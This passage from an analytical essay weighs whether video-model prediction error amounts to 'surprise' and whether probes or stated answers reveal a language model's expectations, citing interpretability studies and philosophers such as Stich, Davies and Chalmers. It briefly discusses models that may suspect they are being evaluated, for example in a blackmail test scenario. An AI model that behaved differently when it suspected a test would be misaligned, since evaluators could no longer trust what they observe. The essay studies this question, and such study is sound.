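### Is the error in the right place?

Averaging the error over the whole picture also hides where the error comes from. If a ball vanishes in the lower left but the extra error comes from the upper right, the model still gets the pair right, perhaps for a reason unrelated to the ball. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, therefore marked the frames and patches in which each violation was visible. They counted a pair as correct if the error was higher for the impossible video than for the possible one, measuring it first over the whole picture and then only over the marked patches.

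They give a full breakdown for 150 pairs and one small V-JEPA model, which they trained on head-camera video from young children. The figures come from early in its training.

| | Right at the violation | Wrong at the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Right over the whole picture | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong over the whole picture | 24 | 60 |

The usual test would credit the model with 66 pairs (47 + 19). In 19 of these, or 29%, the error at the violation was not higher for the impossible video. In one of them, the difference in error was +0.0007 over the whole picture but −0.032 at the violation. Saying that the vanishing or misplaced object "surprised" the model in such cases would be misleading. In the other 24 disputed pairs, the usual test missed extra error at the violation.

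These counts come from a model that did worse than guessing, so they don't show how often a more capable model is right for the wrong reason. It was right on 44% of pairs over the whole picture and 47% at the violation. If coin tosses had decided both measures for every pair, each cell of the table would have contained about 37 or 38 pairs, so some of the 47 pairs that both measures got right could also be luck.

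Xu and Cai found mixed results for other models. On videos that tested whether objects move along continuous paths, a model with the same size and training data as the V-JEPA that scored 98% on IntPhys was about 68% accurate with error measured over the whole picture and 73% accurate with error measured at the violation. This increase supports the view that the violation itself caused the extra error. But on the same videos, the accuracy of the model that Su and colleagues had trained on the three children's recordings fell from about 80% to 54%, so most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the picture.

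Agreement between the two measures is not a sign of understanding either. In Xu and Cai's own model, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs before training, 59% early in training and 89% at the end, when accuracy was still near 50%.

Error outside the marked patches may sometimes be caused by the violation. V-JEPA's encoder processes all the patches together, so a missing ball can change the vectors for the floor around it. The 19 pairs may therefore not be accidents, but they are poor evidence that the model expected the ball to be there.

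### A sphere that stops and a sphere that falls through

Even extra error in the right place does not establish what the model predicted. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, simulated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the sphere either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Of these four combinations, only stopping on the platform and falling through the opening were physically possible.

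In both settings, V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the sphere stopped than when it kept falling. Over the opening, the error was therefore higher for the impossible event, as expected. But with the platform in place, the error was higher when the sphere came to rest on it than when the sphere passed straight through, which is impossible. Researchers who had tested only the opening might have concluded that the model expects unsupported objects to fall.

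Hristov and colleagues also used separate scenes to set a threshold above which they classified an event as impossible. This threshold wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible events, including every one in which a sphere came to rest on the platform.

The model may still have expected something. Its errors would make sense if it predicted that falling things keep falling whatever lies beneath them, a mistaken rule rather like the infants' rule about boxes. But a sudden stop might also be harder to predict for another reason. The error can't distinguish these explanations, because it measures only the distance between the prediction and the outcome, not what the model predicted. An experimenter could train a probe to read the sphere's position from encoded vectors and then apply it to the predicted ones. If the predicted vectors placed the sphere below the platform, the model would have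 made a specific mistake about the sphere's position.

Appearance and motion also affect the error. In a different set of videos, Hristov and colleagues found that replacing a clip with a single repeated frame usually raised V-JEPA 2's error, while changing the colours throughout a clip lowered it. In that test, the encoder had access to the frames it was supposed to predict, so the result may not apply to ordinary forecasting. In another test, a linear probe on V-JEPA 2's activations distinguished possible from impossible events 58% of the time, so the activations carry some information about what is physically possible, whether or not the prediction error reflects it.

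### Predictions that the model never checks

Unlike a language model writing its own text, V-JEPA can't influence what it predicts, so its predicted vectors are not plans. They also have a clear standard of correctness, because training adjusted the predictor to match the vectors the encoder computes from the actual video.

However, that standard depends on the encoder. If the encoder ignored colour, a red ball could turn blue without causing any error. If it gave every video the same vector, the predictor could always be right while predicting nothing about the world. The choice of layer also matters. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 did better on the surprise test with vectors from the middle of the encoder than from its final layers.

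The training task also differs somewhat from forecasting, since V-JEPA learned to fill in blocks that stayed hidden for the whole clip. When Garrido and colleagues also hid the last quarter of each clip during training, the model did slightly worse on IntPhys. If training determines a state's function, the function of these vectors is to fill in what is hidden, and researchers who treat them as forecasts are putting them to a new use.

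The word "surprise" is harder to justify. At test time, the experimenters compute the error, and no part of the network uses it or compares the predicted vectors with what follows. The model processes the next set of frames without any record that its last prediction failed. If a ball has vanished, later predictions may leave it out, but only because it is missing from the new frames. Even the thin kind of surprise that Davidson's critics have in mind requires a system to register a mismatch and adjust, and the error led to adjustments only during training.

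Infants also explore more after an expectation fails. In *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, Perez and Feigenson (2022) attribute this to a search for an explanation rather than to general excitement.

A model can expect something without being able to notice that it was wrong, just as a sealed weather forecast can be wrong even if nobody opens it. But if a representation must also guide what a system does, V-JEPA's final predictions are weak candidates for representations, since nothing in the model uses them. States earlier in the predictor are better candidates. If one of them encodes the position of a hidden ball, an experimenter could replace it with the matching state from a video where the ball is somewhere else, and the predicted vectors should then encode the new position.

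Some related models also take an action as input, so a planning program can compare the predicted results of several actions and choose the action whose result is closest to a goal. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports higher prediction errors for one such model when objects jumped to random places. Hristov and colleagues found that this model and two others had higher errors when they received the wrong action, so their predictions depend on what the system is about to do. A planner that relies on a mistaken prediction can make the system push a block the wrong way, even if nothing in the system measures the error.

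## When a model's internals and its answers disagree, which is the model's own expectation?

Unlike V-JEPA, a language model gives answers that its vectors could contradict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found an extreme case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B the premises of a logical argument and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It did in 600 cases, and in the other 600 a single change to the conclusion meant it didn't. The model answered YES all 1,200 times and so scored 50%, but a linear probe on its activations classified 89.8% of the same conclusions correctly.

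Whether the model knew the answers but gave different ones depends on what happened to the information between its activations and its output.

### A model that always answered yes

Villuri and colleagues tried to rule out shortcuts. Their arguments had 30 logical structures, each written for 20 subjects, and they always tested the probe on a structure missing from its training data. Word overlap between the premises and conclusion had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.96 for the probe. The best evidence comes from conclusions in which two things had swapped roles, as if "the clerk paid the baker" had become "the baker paid the clerk". On these, a probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them. On negated conclusions, a probe scored 0.93 even without the premises, so the overall figure partly reflects how plausible a conclusion sounds by itself.

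The model answers YES when its margin, which is its score for YES minus its score for NO, is above 0. This margin is much like the δ that Zhang and colleagues measured. It was usually higher for conclusions that followed than for those that didn't (an AUROC of 0.89), but it was above 0 for every conclusion, so the model always answered YES. When the researchers raised the threshold from 0 to about 2.9, a value they chose without using the structure they were testing, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. The miscalibrated threshold therefore accounts for about 31 of the 40 percentage points between the answers and the probe.

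Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The model then got 81% right, and the margins shifted down to centre on 0 while mostly keeping their order. In versions of the model with 4 and 8 billion weights, the margin was nearly as informative as the probe, with AUROCs of about 0.98 and 0.99. The probe was still right on 63% of the 4-billion-weight model's 82 wrong answers.

Other failures had nothing to do with the threshold. The largest version sometimes wrote replies with neither YES nor NO. When the researchers replaced those words with A and B, the 4-billion-weight model's margin was almost perfectly backwards in one arrangement, as if the model had attached its verdicts to the wrong letters. An answer can therefore conflict with an internal state for mundane reasons, without the model concealing anything.

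### Predicting an opponent

Playing against an opponent requires prediction, unlike judging an argument. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied three open models in games with hidden information. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B in every round, and the opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model has to work out from earlier rounds. The researchers read an estimate of this probability from the model's activations just before its move, and separately asked the model to estimate it.

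The decoded estimates were more accurate for four of the five hidden facts tested, including the opponent's probability of choosing A and, in a version of poker, an opponent's card. But for the probability of choosing A, a linear predictor given only the information in the prompt did nearly as well. This probability is close to a simple count of past moves, so the probe could have done the counting itself. That explanation doesn't work for facts that take more calculation, such as a game's equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by switching alone), because the same predictor was close to guessing on those.

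The opposite happened in a game called The Chameleon, in which every player except the chameleon knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the chameleon tries to work out the word from the others' clues. When the hidden fact was the secret word, the model's stated guess was more accurate than the one decoded from its activations. Sobotka and colleagues attribute this to their decoding method. They compared the activations with the model's own vectors for the possible words, which is a cruder way to read them than training a probe. An apparent disagreement between a model and its internals may therefore come from the decoding method.

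Neither the decoded nor the stated estimates had much influence on the models' moves. Suppose a player who chooses A earns 6 points if the opponent chooses A and 2 if the opponent chooses B, while a player who chooses B earns 3 and 5. If the opponent chooses A 30% of the time, A earns 3.2 points on average and B earns 4.4, so a player with that estimate should choose B. In about 95% of games, the best move according to the decoded estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved 96% of the possible improvement. The models also earned less than they would have by acting on their stated estimates.

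One reason was a bias towards the letter A. When A was the best move, the models often gave it a probability above 90%, but their probabilities were much less decisive when the best move was B. The bias persisted even when A was no longer the first option. Steering the activations towards a different opponent strategy shifted the models' play towards how they would play against that opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. So the decoded state has a small influence on the moves. In the newer GPT-5.4 mini, whose activations outsiders can't read, the gap between beliefs and moves largely closed when there were two possible moves and reopened when there were three.

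### Asking can change the state

Two measurements can also disagree because they concern different moments. *Don't Ask* tested eight models with 1 to 27 billion weights in 100 conversations each. After every reply, the model rated how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was on a scale from 0 to 9. The study also read probes for the same states before and after the rating question. Where a rating clearly rose and fell with its probe, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings when read before the question and 13.6% when read afterwards.

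Asking the models about their feelings moved the probes' readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Asking about the length of the previous reply moved them just as far, so the shift wasn't specific to questions about feelings. Steering along a probe's direction changed the models' ratings, which suggests that the models use these states when they answer. But the state they use is largely one that the question helped to produce.

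These were ratings of moods rather than expectations, and today's leading models may behave differently. Still, the result is another reason not to rely on asking a model afterwards whether it suspected a test.

### Subdoxastic states

*Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) describes an experiment that raises a similar problem for people. E. H. Hess showed men two photographs of the same young woman, one of which he had retouched to make her pupils larger. The men usually found her more attractive in that photograph but couldn't say why. Something in each man must have registered the size of the pupils and affected his judgement, but Stich denies that the man believed the pupils were larger. He calls such states subdoxastic, meaning that they have content and help to produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

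Stich gives two reasons for this verdict. People can normally report what they believe, and they can combine a belief with almost any other to reach a new conclusion. If a man believed that the pupils were larger and noticed that the earlobes were larger, he would probably conclude that several features were larger, but the state that merely registered the pupils doesn't lead him to that conclusion.

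Some of the men might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. Stich thinks they would then have formed a new belief, whereas a woman who tells someone her mother's maiden name is recalling a belief she already had. The ratings in *Don't Ask* look more like new judgements than recollections.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman had argued that such states are beliefs. He said that judging distance involves inference from the stimulation of the retina, and that only beliefs can take part in inference. Stich accepts that perception may involve inference but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. If Stich is right, a network can compute with a state without believing its content.

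Many decoded states are probably subdoxastic by these tests. The features for the sound at the end of a couplet's first line help a model choose a rhyme, but there is little evidence that they help it do anything else. In most of the models that Ma and Rui studied, the copy of the rhyme at the line break seems to have no effect, even on the choice of rhyme.

The games offer more direct evidence of isolation. The models' activations encoded an opponent's strategy in one test and a game's equilibrium in another. In a further test, the models had to identify which of two possible opponents they faced, knowing what each would gain from every outcome but not their strategies. They needed to work out two equilibria and compare them with the opponent's past moves. Some models' internal estimates were close to chance, although the larger models' estimates were right more than 75% of the time when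 the prompt stated the two strategies. The models seem to have been able to compute each piece of information but not combine them, at least before they wrote anything. The task was harder in other ways too, so isolation may be only part of the explanation.

The verdict in the model that always said YES is harder to classify. The model failed to report it, but Stich allows that something may block a person's access to a belief. Here the obstacle was the threshold, and four examples removed it. Nobody has tested how widely the model can use the verdict. An experimenter could tell the model that an insurer pays a claim only if a certain conclusion follows and that unpaid claims go to court, then ask what will happen to the claim. The verdict would look like a belief if it affected the answers to many such questions, and subdoxastic if it affected only the choice between YES and NO.

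Researchers could test in the same way whether a model suspects it is being evaluated. If it suspects that a blackmail scenario is a test, it should also doubt that the engineer in the scenario exists.

### Tacit knowledge

Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, from 1990, is less demanding. It covers rules that guide what a system does even though the system doesn't store them in an explicit form. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have such knowledge. Davies set three conditions, which Budding illustrates with a network that completes sentences about landmarks in Paris and Berlin:

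1. The network's inputs and outputs have meanings, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
2. A single mechanism handles all the inputs that depend on the same fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's being in Paris.
3. Those inputs share some property that engages the mechanism.

A network that had memorised every sentence separately could give the same answers, but it would fail the second condition. Intervening on the networks can distinguish them. Changing a single mechanism that handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower should change all the answers about the tower, whereas changing one memorised sentence should change only one answer.

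Davies thought that neural networks fail the third condition because the same word produces slightly different patterns in different contexts, as "coffee" does in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns only need to be similar enough for the network to process them in the same way. She cites work from 2022 in which Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edited model also wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. Budding treats this as preliminary evidence that some models meet Davies's conditions, but leaves open whether tacit knowledge amounts to knowledge in a fuller sense.

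Stich's first example of a subdoxastic state is a speaker's stored grammar. Stored grammar is also a standard example of tacit knowledge, so a state can be tacit knowledge without being a belief. Tacit knowledge is also different from an expectation. A model's tacit knowledge that couplets rhyme would be a standing state in its weights, and that state could help explain why the model comes to expect "rabbit" at a particular line break.

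Davies's second condition is still a useful test for decoded states. Villuri and colleagues' probe worked on logical structures that were new to it, which suggests that the model represents valid conclusions with a common state across different structures. But they didn't intervene on the activations, so they haven't shown that this state helps to produce the answers.

### Weighing the internal state against the answer

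People who say that a model knows more than it shows usually treat the internal state as what the model really thinks. The accuracy of decoded states is poor evidence for this, because an expectation can be wrong. Suppose an opponent has played A in 4 of 10 rounds, but a model gives the first few rounds so much weight that it plays as if the opponent chose A 60% of the time. Its activations may still record all ten moves. A probe trained to predict the opponent's true strategy will then tend to recover 40% rather than the mistaken 60% that guides the model's play.

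An error like this is realistic, because Sobotka and colleagues found that the first and most recent moves were the easiest to read from Llama's activations. They define an "internal belief" as the most accurate estimate a linear probe can read, and add that it need not be a belief in the philosophical sense. This definition suits a study of how well a model could have played, but a researcher who wants to know what the model expected would do better to train the probe on the model's own later moves.

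The case for treating the internal state as the model's own expectation is strongest when that state also explains the answers. In the model that always said YES, once the threshold moved, the answers ordered the conclusions in much the same way as the internal state did. It is reasonable to say that this model had judged the arguments, mostly correctly, and that its answers failed to express the judgement. Every conclusion had passed the original threshold, whatever it was about, so the model wasn't hiding anything.

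The case for treating a model's answer as its own expectation is stronger in more capable models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas (kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments). Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models, a single number for each case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the other answers well. The predictions usually ranked a pair of cases correctly 80–95% of the time. These models' stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the inferred number. Weaker models' answers were much less consistent.

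If what a model says it expects also predicts its choices, we have much the same reason to accept it as we have to accept a person's sincere word. However, the study examined only outputs, so these models might also carry more accurate information that they don't use. We have no such reason to trust an answer that stays the same whatever the evidence. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES regardless of the argument, so its YES was not an opinion about any particular one.

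### Two sets of beliefs, or no single fact

People also say one thing and act on another. In *Believe It or Not*, Thompson (2016) mentions a hiker who trembles on a sturdy, transparent outcrop over the Grand Canyon but sincerely denies that he is afraid. Perhaps he irrationally believes both that he is safe and that he isn't. Or his mind may be fragmented, as philosophers such as David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker proposed, with separate sets of beliefs that guide different behaviour. Each set can be consistent even if the two conflict. Tamar Gendler instead attributes the trembling to a more primitive kind of state, which she calls an "alief". Thompson thinks philosophers have given too little reason to add new kinds of state like this, because existing categories, including Stich's, may be enough.

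A language model could be fragmented too. Claude, for example, seems to use separate mechanisms for the colour of bananas and for the truth of the sentence "Bananas are yellow". But a fragment should guide behaviour in a way that makes sense given what it represents. The bias towards the letter A doesn't, because no belief about the opponent would explain preferring a letter regardless of which move it stood for. We also don't seem to need fragments to explain the model that always said YES, since one ordering and a movable threshold explain most of what it did.

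*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* provides some further evidence against fragmentation. A second set of beliefs might have shown up as a second hidden number for each case, but allowing two numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. A convincing example of fragmentation would be a model that consistently made one group of decisions as if a test were likely and another as if it were not.

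Sometimes there may be no single fact about what a model expects. In the games, the decoded estimate was usually accurate but had little influence on the moves. The stated estimate was usually less accurate, and the models underused it too. The moves depended partly on a letter. Researchers can describe each of these in detail, but further measurement might never reveal which one was the model's expectation of the opponent's next move.

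However, not every disagreement justifies that conclusion. Accepting it for Qwen3-0.6B would have meant missing the threshold, which explained most of the gap.

### Whose expectation is it?

A model's internal state may also reflect its own expectation while its answer expresses that of a character it is playing. An actor playing Romeo knows that Juliet is only asleep, but he speaks as Romeo, who believes that she is dead. The actor's words conflict with his own beliefs, but he is neither confused nor dishonest.

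The smallest part of a model that could have an expectation is a single component. If one attention head encodes a coming word but no later part of the network uses that information, there is little reason to attribute an expectation to the whole network. The verdict in Qwen3-0.6B was not isolated in this way, because it reached the scores used to choose the model's answer.

A network also has to represent what other people expect. Suppose a user writes that her parcel is coming on Tuesday, and pastes in a delivery notice that says Thursday. The model's activations may encode both days. The model needs "Tuesday" to interpret her plan to stay at home that day, but Tuesday is her expectation. "Thursday" is a better candidate for the model's own, especially if it shapes the model's advice. As with Anna and the red cup, a probe that found only the days would not show whose expectations they were.

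*Don't Ask* found a similar difficulty with the models' ratings of themselves. These self-ratings were associated almost as strongly with the models' ratings of the user as with their ratings of "the assistant", which is the same subject in the third person. The self-ratings may therefore have partly measured the mood of the conversation.

Some researchers describe everything a language model writes as role play. On this view, the network portrays a character, usually a helpful assistant, and any expectations in the text are the character's. Berger and Dung (2026) object in *Mask or Mind?* that this view has many versions, that researchers apply them inconsistently, and that what each version predicts is unclear.

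*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that we can at least make sense of the characters that models produce as having minds. It also argues that these minds are not part of any one model, so a character can continue even if several models take turns to produce it. If that is right, an activation that never affects what the character says or does is unlikely to be the character's expectation. It might still be the network's, just as the actor playing Romeo knows that Juliet is asleep when Romeo does not.

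The comparison with an actor may be misleading, though, because a network may have no point of view apart from the characters it produces, whereas an actor has a life outside the play. When Ghosh's models answered as a scholar living in 1500, the truth probes' readings shifted along with the answers and were closer to the scholar's beliefs than to those of an actor playing the part.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers asks what holds a model's apparent beliefs without first settling whether models have minds. He says that a system has a "quasi-belief" that p if we can interpret it as behaving like something that believes p. If what a probe detects makes no difference to anything the system would do, it is therefore not a quasi-belief. A verdict that appears in the model's answers once the prompt contains four examples is a better candidate.

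Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that we will eventually have to decide whether a quasi-belief is a real belief. We could say that the 1960s chatbot ELIZA had a quasi-desire to know more about its user, but the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't seem to Congdon to be one of degree. This is a fair complaint about the term, but even if we decided that models have real beliefs, we would still have to work out which of two conflicting states was the belief.

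Chalmers argues that quasi-beliefs belong to the thread, which is the sequence of processing that carries on one conversation, even if the provider switches to another model halfway through. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises his reasons for choosing the thread over the model or the hardware. He rejects the model because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and because it behaves too differently in different conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. He rejects the hardware because a provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once.

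Beckmann and Butlin are more favourable to the "virtual instance", meaning one model running on one conversation, though they think two views based on personas are also strong. Part of their argument answers Jonathan Birch, who had objected that little besides the transcript links one step of a conversation to the next, so no lasting subject could span them. They reply that at every new token, the model also draws on the results of its earlier processing, which never appear in the text. For Llama 3 70B at the 101st token, they count 64,000 links (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions), each carrying a list of 128 numbers.

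Such links could let a state at the line break affect the end of a couplet without appearing in the text. If a provider switched models after the line break, the new model would normally receive only the transcript. It might come to expect "rabbit" too, but it would have to form that expectation afresh. A thread can pass an expectation from one model to another only if the text states it. Unverbalised expectations therefore seem to belong to a virtual instance rather than a thread, at least when a conversation involves more than one model.

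An expectation may belong to a single run rather than to the model in general. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* let models begin their reasoning, split the run into several branches, and compared the beliefs expressed in each. The beliefs changed enough during reasoning that it can be useful to attribute them to a particular run. A probe reading from one run is then evidence about the model's expectation in that run, but much weaker evidence about its expectation in another conversation.
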